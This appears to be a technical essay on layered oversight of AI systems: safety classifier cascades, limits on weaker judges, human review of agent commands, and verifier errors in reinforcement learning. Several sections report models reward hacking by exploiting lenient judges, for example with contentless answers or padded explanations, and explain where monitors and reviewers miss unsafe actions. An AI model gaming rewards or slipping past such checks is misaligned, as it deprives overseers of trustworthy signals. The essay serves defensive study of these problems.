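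| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks on input and output | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is beyond doubt, but the improvement in security is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Even if every attempt were comparable, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the oldest system's measured rate.

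Cunningham and colleagues also limit what the classifier can do when it disagrees with the probe. For an escalated conversation, the final score is

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where higher scores mean more harmful. If the cut-off were zero and the probe scored 2, the classifier would have to score below about −2.4 to release the conversation. A mildly reassuring score isn't enough. In Claude Code, by contrast, the careful review can release an action entirely on its own judgment.

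The blend also works because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers, which fits the advice to vary the evidence.

In Google's cascade for catching requests to help with cyberattacks, a probe that takes little compute can both approve and block requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets requests below the lower threshold through, flags those above the upper one, and has a language model decide the rest. The best cascade sent about 8% of requests to the language model and had a lower weighted error than either check alone, though the error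 bars were wide.

The probe and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different weaknesses. The probe wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions that resemble attacks (7%, compared with 14% for Flash), but it missed more attacks spread over several messages (26%, compared with 14%). Sending Flash more than the best share of requests made the cascade worse, presumably because Flash then replaced correct verdicts from the probe with wrong ones. A cascade therefore shouldn't automatically give the more expensive check the harder cases or the final decision.

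### Small model, large model, human

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, study a cascade that ends with a person. It answers multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. A small model answers the question.
2. A model judges whether the answer is correct. From the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the system estimates the chance that the answer is right, which is its confidence. It also estimates how precisely it knows that chance, which is its uncertainty. Both estimates rely on 100 questions with known answers.
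3. If the uncertainty is too high, the question goes to a human.
4. Otherwise, the system accepts the answer if the confidence is above a threshold, and passes the question to a larger model if it isn't.
5. The larger model writes a new answer. The system accepts it unless its uncertainty is too high, in which case a human decides.

The last step tests the larger model's answer for uncertainty but not for confidence. The system could accept an answer with an estimated 30% chance of being right if the uncertainty in that estimate was low. A company using this design to approve actions would need to add a minimum confidence.

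The thresholds aim to minimise a total risk:

$$R = P(\text{wrong and not sent to a human}) + \lambda_c\, E[\text{computing cost}] + \lambda_a\, P(\text{sent to a human})$$

Fanconi and van der Schaar set $\lambda_a$ to 0.1, so the penalty for asking a human is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty for computing grows with the size of the model and the length of the text, and each token (word fragment) written counts five times as much as one read. With their value of $\lambda_c$, running an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 250 tokens and writes 200 carries exactly the same penalty as asking a human expert. In practice, an expert costs far more than such a run, so a company would have to choose its own weights, which could change the results.

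The main experiment used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Efficiency was the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing, and the baseline was sending every question to the larger model. When the larger model judged the small model's answers, the cascade was 118% more efficient than the baseline on easy school science questions and 38% more efficient on hard ones, but it showed no measurable gain on two sets of medical exam questions. When the small model judged its own answers, there was no clear gain on any set.

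When the cascade included the human and adjusted its thresholds over 1,000 questions, it had a lower total risk than either model alone on three of the four sets. The exception was the US medical licensing exam, probably because the confidence estimates were poor. The later conference version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (2025), added a test of general knowledge and reports that the cascade was more accurate and cheaper than single models in most cases. These models are small and old, but a newer cascade would also depend on passing on the right answers.

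A cascade would also need a larger model that is right where the small one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a fast classifier that grades work against a list of criteria and gives a confidence for each verdict. On the errors Jev was most confident about, three language-model judges repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

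A cascade wouldn't normally pass on verdicts that confident, so these errors would remain whatever verdict the next judge would have given. But the overlap shows that lowering the threshold to include them would achieve little. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, a cascade that started with Jev and passed cases to these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The benefit was mostly lower cost, since the language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

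### Limiting what a weaker check may do

A company can limit the damage from a weak check by restricting which decisions that check may make. In the running example of 10,000 actions, the sound verifier blocks 60 unsafe actions, approves 8,940 safe ones and leaves 1,000 undecided. Suppose that, on every group of actions, a judge has the same error rates as Anthropic's full two-stage classifier.

| What the judge may do | Unsafe actions that run | Safe actions blocked or held |
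| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto the verifier's approvals, with undecided actions held | 0 | about 996 |
| Approve undecided actions | about 7 | about 4 |
| Approve undecided actions and overrule the verifier's blocks | about 17 | about 4 |

A judge that can only veto can't make the pipeline less safe, because every action that runs still needs the verifier's approval. This holds even if an attacker controls the judge completely, though the attacker could then block all the work. A judge that can overrule the verifier's blocks lets through as many unsafe actions as it would with no verifier.

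If the verifier's rules are perfect, the veto has no benefit and blocks 36 safe actions. It is useful for catching mistakes in the rules. Suppose the written policy omits a condition, and 10 of the 8,940 approved actions are in fact unsafe. The judge would stop about 8 of them, with four or five false alarms for each one stopped. That would be worthwhile for payments, but only if the judge can recognise the omitted condition.

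Veto power alone does nothing for the undecided actions, which stay on hold. A compromise is to let the judge change the default only when it can point to evidence that a simple program can check. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tried this for choosing among several answers that a small model had written to the same question. Their rule for questions with supporting documents has three parts:

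- The default is the answer that most of the attempts agree on.
- The judge's favourite replaces it only if the favourite appears word for word in the documents and the default doesn't.
- If neither appears, a newly derived answer can replace the default, provided that it does appear.

They fixed the rule and then tried it once on 30 new questions:

| How the system chose | Right answers out of 30 |
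| --- | --- |
| First attempt | 4 |
| Majority answer | 6 |
| Judge with full authority | 3 |
| Judge under the evidence rule | 8 |

Choosing answers with the judge on its own was the worst method, but the same judge, with unchanged preferences, was part of the best one. The rule kept the majority answer on 22 questions, used the answer the judge preferred on 4, and used a newly derived answer on the other 4. It never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

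This result is small, and it can't all be credited to restricting the judge. The rule beat the majority vote by two questions, and one or both may have come from the newly derived answers, which the judge with full authority didn't have. The majority vote also had only six right answers that a judge could overturn. On a larger set of 300 questions, the judge with full authority scored 15.7%, slightly above the majority's 15.3%, so it was nearly useless there but not harmful. The evidence rule scored 17.3%, gaining six answers over the majority and losing none, which better supports the claim that the rule is safe.

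Zhang and colleagues also report a gain on 500 arithmetic problems, from 56.8% with the judge to 58.2% with their method. For arithmetic, however, the method ignores the judge's preference and returns a separately checked calculation where there is one. The gain therefore supports using checkable evidence, but it isn't evidence about how to restrict a judge.

The protection is only as good as the evidence test. A test that matches words can't establish that a passage answers the question, and it rejects a correct answer that the documents phrase differently. The rule can still do harm when the documents contain only the wrong answer. For an agent's actions, the evidence should be harder to produce by accident, such as a database entry showing that the customer approved this exact refund. If the verifier can read that entry, the system can run the verifier again and doesn't need the judge's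 verdict.

The same idea could make Claude Code's careful review stricter. The review would allow a flagged overwrite of shared history only if the user had named that operation, so a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) wouldn't count as consent. This would cause more false alarms, and Anthropic says its attempts to correct the classifier's mistakes about consent by changing the prompt did more harm than good.

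By August 2026, Anthropic had removed the classifier's power to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in this category, so the limit prevents it from misjudging consent but not from missing the leak.

### The price of a veto

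Each check with a veto adds its own false alarms. If $k$ independent checks each block a share $f$ of safe actions, together they block

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If any check can veto an action and their false alarms are independent, ten checks that each have a false-alarm rate of 0.4% block about 4% of safe actions. Five checks with the 8.5% rate of Anthropic's fast filter block about 36%. Checks that raise false alarms on the same actions block fewer safe actions in total, but they probably also miss the same unsafe actions, so each extra check catches fewer of them.

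An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's misuse filter, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on a general set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on an expert-level set. The filter would therefore have wrongly flagged a chemist's legitimate but difficult questions about 17 times as often as a student's general ones. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of security. A company that adds a veto should measure its false alarms separately on the legitimate work that most resembles misuse.

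## Weaker judges as a fallback during training

The checks described so far review what a finished model proposes, but developers also use checks to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers each question several times and a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely. The check is sometimes inconclusive, so developers need a rule for undecided answers.

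A common training method, GRPO, compares answers to the same question, often eight at a time. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Errors that training can find

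A judge has a fixed error rate when it reviews the answers of a fixed model. When the judge's verdicts are used as the reward, training on them changes the model, which also changes the judge's error rate.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.48, and a quarter of the judge's approvals are wrong. Suppose the judge also accepts one kind of worthless answer 95% of the time, and the model writes it once in every 1,000 answers. Something so rare would hardly show up in a test of the judge. But this answer earns about twice the average reward, so training makes it more common. If each update raised its odds by 10%, it would make up half of the model's answers after about 73 updates, and three-quarters of the judge's approvals would then be wrong.

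Errors that the model can't learn to trigger do much less harm. If a judge accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones at random, a right answer earns on average

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

more than a wrong one. In the example, before the exploit spreads, $J$ is 0.7. As long as $J$ is positive, training still favours right answers, though it learns more slowly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, find that this distinction explains most of the apparent disagreement about noisy rewards. In one study they cover, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still rose from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word left the model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When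 the word worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

The reward alone cannot show that the judge is accepting more wrong answers. Suppose the share of answers accepted rises from 60% to 90% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 60%. The reward rises by half, but accepted answers that are right fall from 48% to 36% of all answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the complete training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Detecting the problem therefore requires some independent evidence about which answers are right.

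### Four ways to treat an unverifiable answer

Suppose a program verifies three of eight answers as right, shows that two are wrong and can't decide the other three, of which two are in fact right. The advantages depend heavily on what the developer does with those three:

| Treatment of the undecided answers | Verified right | Shown wrong | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give no reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
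| Leave them out of the update | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Use a lenient judge that approves all three | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Ask a person, who labels them correctly | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 if right, −1.29 if wrong |

Giving undecided answers no reward discourages them as strongly as wrong ones, so the model learns to write answers its checker can judge. This can be harmless, as when a model learns to put its final answer in the expected format. But Gupta and Joshi also mention a model that started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. The effect is probably worst on hard questions. In one test they cite, a checker rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. A model trained with that checker would get no reward for about half of its right answers to the hardest problems, where it has most to learn.

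A checker may also accept no flawed outputs because it isn't working. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a standard validator accepted none of 80 flawed tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them. A developer who records only "accepted" or "not accepted" can't tell this failure from successful checking.

Leaving undecided answers out of the update removes the direct penalty, but it lets the model avoid being marked wrong. An approach that usually fails does better if its answers cannot be checked, for example because they run past the length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving out these cut-off answers helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

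The model also gets no practice on questions where no answer can be checked. Developers may add to this imbalance by choosing checkable tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible, and says that most of its own tasks were chosen partly for that reason. This is good advice for getting a reliable reward, but skills such as open-ended help then have to come from other training or carry over from the checkable tasks.

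A learned judge provides a reward on every question, but if it is more lenient than the program, it creates the opposite incentive, for the model to make its wrong answers harder for the program to verify. In the table, a wrong answer gets −1.73 if the program can check it and +0.58 if only the judge can.

A person's labels avoid these distortions to the extent that the person is right, but people can't label answers nearly as fast as training produces them.

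### A direct comparison of fallbacks

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, compared several fallbacks on maths problems without an answer key. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and the system takes the most common one, translates it into the proof language Lean and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, every answer that matches gets a reward of 1. If it doesn't, a fallback sets the rewards. These are average scores on nine benchmarks for three small models:

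| Fallback when the proof fails | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Reward the most common answer anyway | 31.0 |
| Reward a randomly chosen answer | 31.7 |
| Give no reward | 35.8 |
| ResZero, the paper's own method | 37.1 |

Training with a real answer key scored 37.0.

Rewarding the most common answer after a failed proof makes the proof irrelevant, because that answer gets the same reward either way. By the paper's formula, this is identical to a majority vote with no proof checker, which scored 35.0 in a separate comparison. Chen and colleagues take the 4-point gap between the two as evidence that rewarding a consensus after a failed proof is especially harmful. But scores under identical rewards should differ only by chance, so the gap more likely comes from unstable training or some other difference between the runs. The gap was 7 points on the largest model, and variation this large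 makes ResZero's 1.3-point advantage over no reward look much less certain.

ResZero slightly penalises the most common answer and distributes rewards among the others according to how many of them agree. Suppose five answers agree, two agree on something else and one matches none of the others. With the paper's settings, the five get −0.002 each, the pair get +0.108 each and the last gets −0.204, so the method mainly rewards the second most common answer. That makes sense if the proof failed because the most common answer was wrong, but less sense if the answer was right and the prover couldn't prove it. The experiment doesn't separate the two cases.

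The proof stage also accepted wrong answers, which made up 15.5% of the answers it accepted, compared with 24.1% for a language-model judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to earlier steps, such as the translation into Lean.

### A judge behind the rules

A common design sends a judge only the answers that exact rules reject. Rule-based maths checkers usually give the same result for a wrong answer as for one they can't match to the answer key, so their rejections include many answers they couldn't judge. To measure how many, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to questions from four maths datasets and used GPT-4o to label them, after confirming that its labels closely matched people's.

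When the rules accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for example because the model wrote 45° where the answer key had π/4. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models. On a set of general science questions, they rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

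Adding a judge helped on this fixed data. On one dataset, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a judge raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.5% to 96.8%, while the share of accepted answers that were right fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%. The selection effect appeared again, with 97.9% of the judge's approvals correct when it reviewed every answer but only 70% correct among the answers the rules had rejected.

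Huang and colleagues then used these combinations as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On two of the three question sets, one judge made the result worse than rules alone:

| Training questions | Rules only | Rules, then a judge that held up | Rules, then the judge that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
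| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The maths scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score comes from GPQA. The judge that kept working was the untuned reasoning model on DeepScaleR and a fine-tuned judge called general-verifier on the other two sets. The judge that failed was a version of the untuned model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge better. With that judge, the science model scored slightly below the 36.4 it had before training. The scores after training come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how badly the runs ended.

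To see what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-4o independently score answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the reward and the GPT-4o score agreed for about 450 training iterations, then the reward jumped while the GPT-4o score fell steeply. The model had learned to submit answers with no real content that the training judge still accepted. On the science questions, the two scores diverged after about 200 iterations.

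Testing the judge on fixed data wouldn't have predicted this, because the data didn't include the answers the model later discovered. On the fixed answers that the rules rejected, fine-tuning had raised the share of the judge's approvals that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it approved from 49% to 62%.

Another fine-tuned judge, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained against it, the reward never differed from the reference by more than 0.004. They suggest that the text of an answer can influence a verdict more easily when the judge writes out its reasoning. That is plausible, but general-verifier also writes out its reasoning, and training against it led to no visible exploitation.

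The untuned judge may have held up only because the model being trained was too weak to find its flaws. In separate tests, simple meaningless answers fooled that judge more than a fifth of the time. So a judge that works when training one model may still fail with a stronger one.

### Lenient and strict errors

The gap between a reward and what the developer wanted usually can't be measured exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where it can. An access policy allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which ones determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain the decisions, and the exact reward is highest when the model cites the features that mattered and no others.

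Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged one stage of this checker at a time and trained the model against each version for 150 steps. The exact checker scored every answer but didn't influence the training. The model started with a true score of 0.731. The table gives both results for versions they ran twice.

| Checker used for the reward | True score after training |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
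| Language model identifies which features the answer cites | 0.865 |
| One policy rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random mistakes about 5% of cited features | 0.821 |
| Random mistakes about 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random mistakes about 30% | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Checks that the relevant features are cited, ignores extras | 0.692 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision, ignores extras | 0.667, 0.639 |

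The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two checkers that ignored extra features. In one run with the last checker, it went from citing about five of the ten features to citing nearly nine. In the other run, the reward reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667.

The checker that looked only at the decision failed differently, because the model nearly always got the decision right. On 137 of the 150 steps, all of the model's answers earned the same reward, so it learned nothing.

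Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of such mistakes, lenient checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. They repeated the work with different software and two models. The last checker in the table again lowered the true score in all ten runs, significantly in seven, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. Lenient errors again did more damage, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). The finding that lenient errors are worse is therefore fairly well supported, but how much worse is very uncertain.

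They recommend erring on the strict side when a developer has to choose. That seems right for a reward that a model can learn to exploit, but less clearly so for random errors. They mention one study of school maths problems in which randomly rejecting right answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. A strict fallback also further encourages the model to give answers that are easy to verify.

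The good result for the language-model judge is reassuring, but it comes from one run of 150 steps. Huang and colleagues' judge failed only after 200 to 450 iterations, so a judge that is harmless early in training may fail later. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards when a judge marks answers against written criteria, but it studies how well agreement with a stronger judge predicts the trained model's performance and doesn't try to establish which errors do harm. A weaker judge may agree with a stronger one on almost every answer and still have a rare flaw that the model can learn to exploit.

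### Where to spend human labels

Each iteration in Huang and colleagues' experiments produced 8,192 answers. If people labeled just 1% of them, they would have to label about 37,000 answers over 450 iterations, so a developer has to choose which answers to label.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a study, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), in which true labels for 20% of problems kept training from collapsing when those problems were carefully chosen, but not when they were random. The study's method normally treats the model's most common answer as correct. A classifier picks out the problems where that answer is unreliable, then estimates where a true label would change the training update most.

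This helps with uncertain answers, but people who see only those never see the wrong answers that a judge confidently accepts. Moya and colleagues therefore audit accepted answers. In their experiment, a small model had to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a wrong answer that the checker would accept. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right.

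The method uses the audits to reduce the number of wrong answers accepted without slowing the overall rise in acceptance. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of the final answers were right, and when a random quarter were audited, 95.2% were. The results are impressive, but they come from a model with only half a billion parameters, on a task with one planted flaw and perfect labels. If a task had many rare flaws, a random sample might contain too few examples of each to correct them.

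Supplying the right reward only occasionally is less effective. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a trusted checker replaced the faulty one on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step was enough to make a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

Labelling also makes the labeller's mistakes part of the reward. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled the stronger reference judge. Training that rewarded answers for convincing human reviewers could presumably teach models to fool them too.

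### A hard filter that some steps can skip

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines an exact checker with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The paper uses this combination to guide a search for solutions to maths and science problems, not to train the model that writes them. Developers also use process reward models as training rewards, however.

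Each step specifies an operation, its inputs and its result. A program redoes the calculation, checks the units and discards any step that fails. The reward model then ranks the remaining steps by how much sense they make for the problem, because the program's check guarantees only that a step is calculated correctly. If a question asks for kinetic energy and a step correctly calculates momentum, the program accepts the step, and the reward model has to identify it as irrelevant.

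The program can't check some operations, such as "geometric insight". It returns "unverified" for these steps, which then skip the filter, and the reward model judges both the calculation and its relevance. Zi and colleagues allow this because a lightweight symbolic engine can't evaluate geometric proofs or abstract deductions, and rejecting every such step would make many problems unsolvable. They also trained the reward model further on faulty calculations so that it could judge the ones the program can't check.

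| Problems | Accuracy with this system | Accuracy with a standard reward model | Operations left unverified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra and calculus | 89.6% | 85.1% | 4.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| Geometry | 71.5% | 68.3% | 38.5% |

The fallback seems useful, although the gain on AIME 2024 is only two of 30 problems. Three favourable comparisons don't establish Zi and colleagues' further claim that the system "strictly lower-bounds" the performance of a traditional reward model, by which they mean it can never do worse.

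An unverified step has no guarantee and is only as reliable as the reward model, and the overall accuracy figures don't measure how often the reward model is wrong on these steps. Later steps also become less certain, because a step can be calculated correctly from a wrong number. If steps went unverified independently at the rates in the table, every step of a five-step solution would be verified about 81% of the time in algebra and calculus, 22% on AIME and 9% in geometry.

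The search can make this worse. At each stage it considers 32 candidate steps and keeps the eight highest-scoring solutions, so it favours steps that the reward model overrates. The filter removes miscalculated steps only if it can check them. The model writing the solution also chooses which operation to name, so if developers used this system as a training reward, the model could learn to describe a doubtful calculation as an "insight" and skip the filter.

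As another fallback, the system lets the model write ordinary Python code when none of the built-in operations fits. The code must run without errors and return the right type of result. Zi and colleagues say this preserves the guarantee, but it is a much weaker guarantee than checking the units and calculation. In their test on longer problems, a system based on Python reached a wrong result without raising an error 21% of the time, compared with 5% for theirs.

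The system has a stricter rule for whole solutions that can't be put into the required format than it has for individual steps. It keeps such a solution as an unverified candidate and selects it only if no verified solution exists. Applying the same rule to individual steps would preserve the guarantee whenever a fully verified route was available. The drawback is that the system would tend to choose algebra over geometry, even on problems where geometry is the better approach.

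## Deferring to a human reviewer

Many companies use human reviewers for cases their automated checks can't decide. The earlier threshold calculation assumed a reviewer who is never wrong, so review was worthwhile whenever it cost less than guessing. Real reviewers make mistakes, get tired and are sometimes busy, so a company also has to ask whether a person is likely to do better than the automated checks on a given case.

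### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced "learning to defer", which means training a model to make this comparison. Suppose a model that looks for skin cancer does badly on melanomas without pigment. If it considered only its own confidence, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if doctors are even worse at spotting such melanomas, patients are better off when the model decides, however unsure it is. The model should also hand over some cases it is fairly confident about, if the doctor knows that illness better. (Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.)

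Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the following rule minimises the system's error rate:

$$\text{defer if } \max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \le P(M = Y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $Y$ is the correct answer and $M$ is the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is correct, and the right side is the chance that the expert's is. If the model is 70% likely to be correct and the expert 60%, the model decides. If the figures are 90% and 97%, the expert decides. When asking the expert carries a penalty, the expert's advantage must exceed it.

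A system has to estimate how likely the expert is to be right from the expert's past decisions. Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used both simulated experts and labels from real people. Those experiments show that deferral can help when reviewers behave as they did in the data, but they don't show that reviewers will still behave that way when they are busy.

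The rule therefore depends on the person being better than the machine on these particular cases, as attentive as when the company measured their accuracy, and available to answer. It also depends on the person's judgment staying the same when they learn that a machine has deferred, or on the company measuring how it changes.

### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic's August 2026 study, which compared 1,053 paid testers with Claude Code's classifier, also tests competence and attention. A research vendor ran it in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The vendor changed only the text of one permission prompt per session, so nothing dangerous could run.

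The testers rejected 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers' attention also seems to fade. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, because those who click through quickly will reach their fiftieth prompt more often. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared.

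These results have other limits. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and some may have reasoned that a deletion in a test environment doesn't matter. A developer looking at their own production database would probably do better, though it's hard to know by how much.

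The study also didn't test deferral, because the classifier had wrongly approved the 116 commands rather than declined to decide on them. With deferral, a person would see far fewer prompts and could learn why each one needed attention. Both changes should help, but even the 17% early in a session is a poor starting point.

Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. At the level of harm to a production system, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

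Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so a low rejection rate is partly correct, and users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more when asked what they want done than when asked whether a particular shell command is dangerous. Users are the best judges of what they want, but they often judge the danger of a command poorly.

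Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes infrastructure therefore makes sense only if that review is very different from clicking through prompts.

### The threshold with a fallible reviewer

The earlier rule used $L$ for the harm from an unsafe action, $B$ for the cost of blocking a safe one, $c$ for the cost of a review and $p$ for the probability that the action is unsafe. If the reviewer misses a share $m$ of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of safe ones, deferring costs

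$$c + m\,p\,L + f\,(1-p)\,B$$

Suppose a reviewer misses 86.4% of unsafe actions, as the testers did, and never blocks a safe one. The second assumption is generous. With $L = 100$, $B = 2$ and $c = 1$, the expected loss from deferring is $1 + 86.4p$. This is lower than the expected loss from allowing only if $p$ is above $1/13.6$, or about 7.4%, and lower than that from blocking only if $p$ is below $1/88.4$, or about 1.1%. No probability meets both conditions, so deferring never has the lowest expected loss.

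| Probability unsafe | Allow | Block | Defer to a perfect reviewer | Defer to a reviewer who catches 90% | Defer to a reviewer who catches 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1.96 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.73 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.32 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1.4 | 1 | 4 | 26.92 |

For a reviewer who never blocks wrongly, deferral can be worthwhile only if

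$$c < (1-m)\,\frac{LB}{L+B}$$

With these costs, the limit on the review cost is 1.96 for a perfect reviewer and 0.27 for one like the testers. If a review costs 1, it is worth requesting only when the reviewer catches at least 51% of unsafe actions.

A reviewer who catches 90% of unsafe actions is worth consulting, but only on actions scored between about 1.1% and 8.3%, whereas a perfect reviewer should get every action scored between 1% and 50%. Above 8.3%, the system should block the action without review, because the fallible reviewer's occasional misses would do more harm than wrongly blocking safe actions. This means the reviewer shouldn't be able to approve the most suspicious actions, even though those seem the most natural ones to show a person.

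In the running example, the second check approves 800 of the 1,000 undecided actions, blocks 40 and sends 160 to a reviewer. With a perfect reviewer, 4 unsafe actions run and the total cost is 600. A reviewer like the testers would also let through about 14 of the 16 unsafe actions among the 160, raising the total cost to about 1,980. Blocking all 160 would bring the total cost to 728, with still only 4 unsafe actions running.

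The advice for possible disasters also changes when the reviewer can make mistakes. One manager might value the loss of a database at 10,000 times the cost of a review, and another at a million times. With a perfect reviewer, both could agree to block any action with more than a 50% chance of causing that loss and review the rest. If the reviewer catches only 90% of the harmful actions, the first manager should block anything above about 0.1%, and the second anything above about 0.001%. They therefore still have to decide how bad the disaster would be, even with human review. If they can't agree, they can hold such actions until a sound check approves them.

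### How people react when a machine defers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether the wording of a deferral matters. They recruited 198 people online to look at photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and say whether each contained an animal. All 80 photographs were ones that an AI model had found too uncertain to decide, but the participants didn't know this. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages:

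| Message | What it told the participant |
| --- | --- |
| None | Nothing about the AI |
| Deferral only | The AI had deferred |
| Prediction only | The AI's best guess |
| Both | The AI had deferred, and its best guess |

People's accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they inferred the photograph was difficult. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy on average, from 60.2% to 57.8%.

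The guess did harm because people and the model found the same photographs difficult. Without seeing the guess, people were right 66.3% of the time when the model was right and 50.5% of the time, about chance, when it was wrong. The guess had less room to help when the model was right, because people were already likely to agree with it. When the model was wrong, the guess alone lowered their accuracy to 41.9%.

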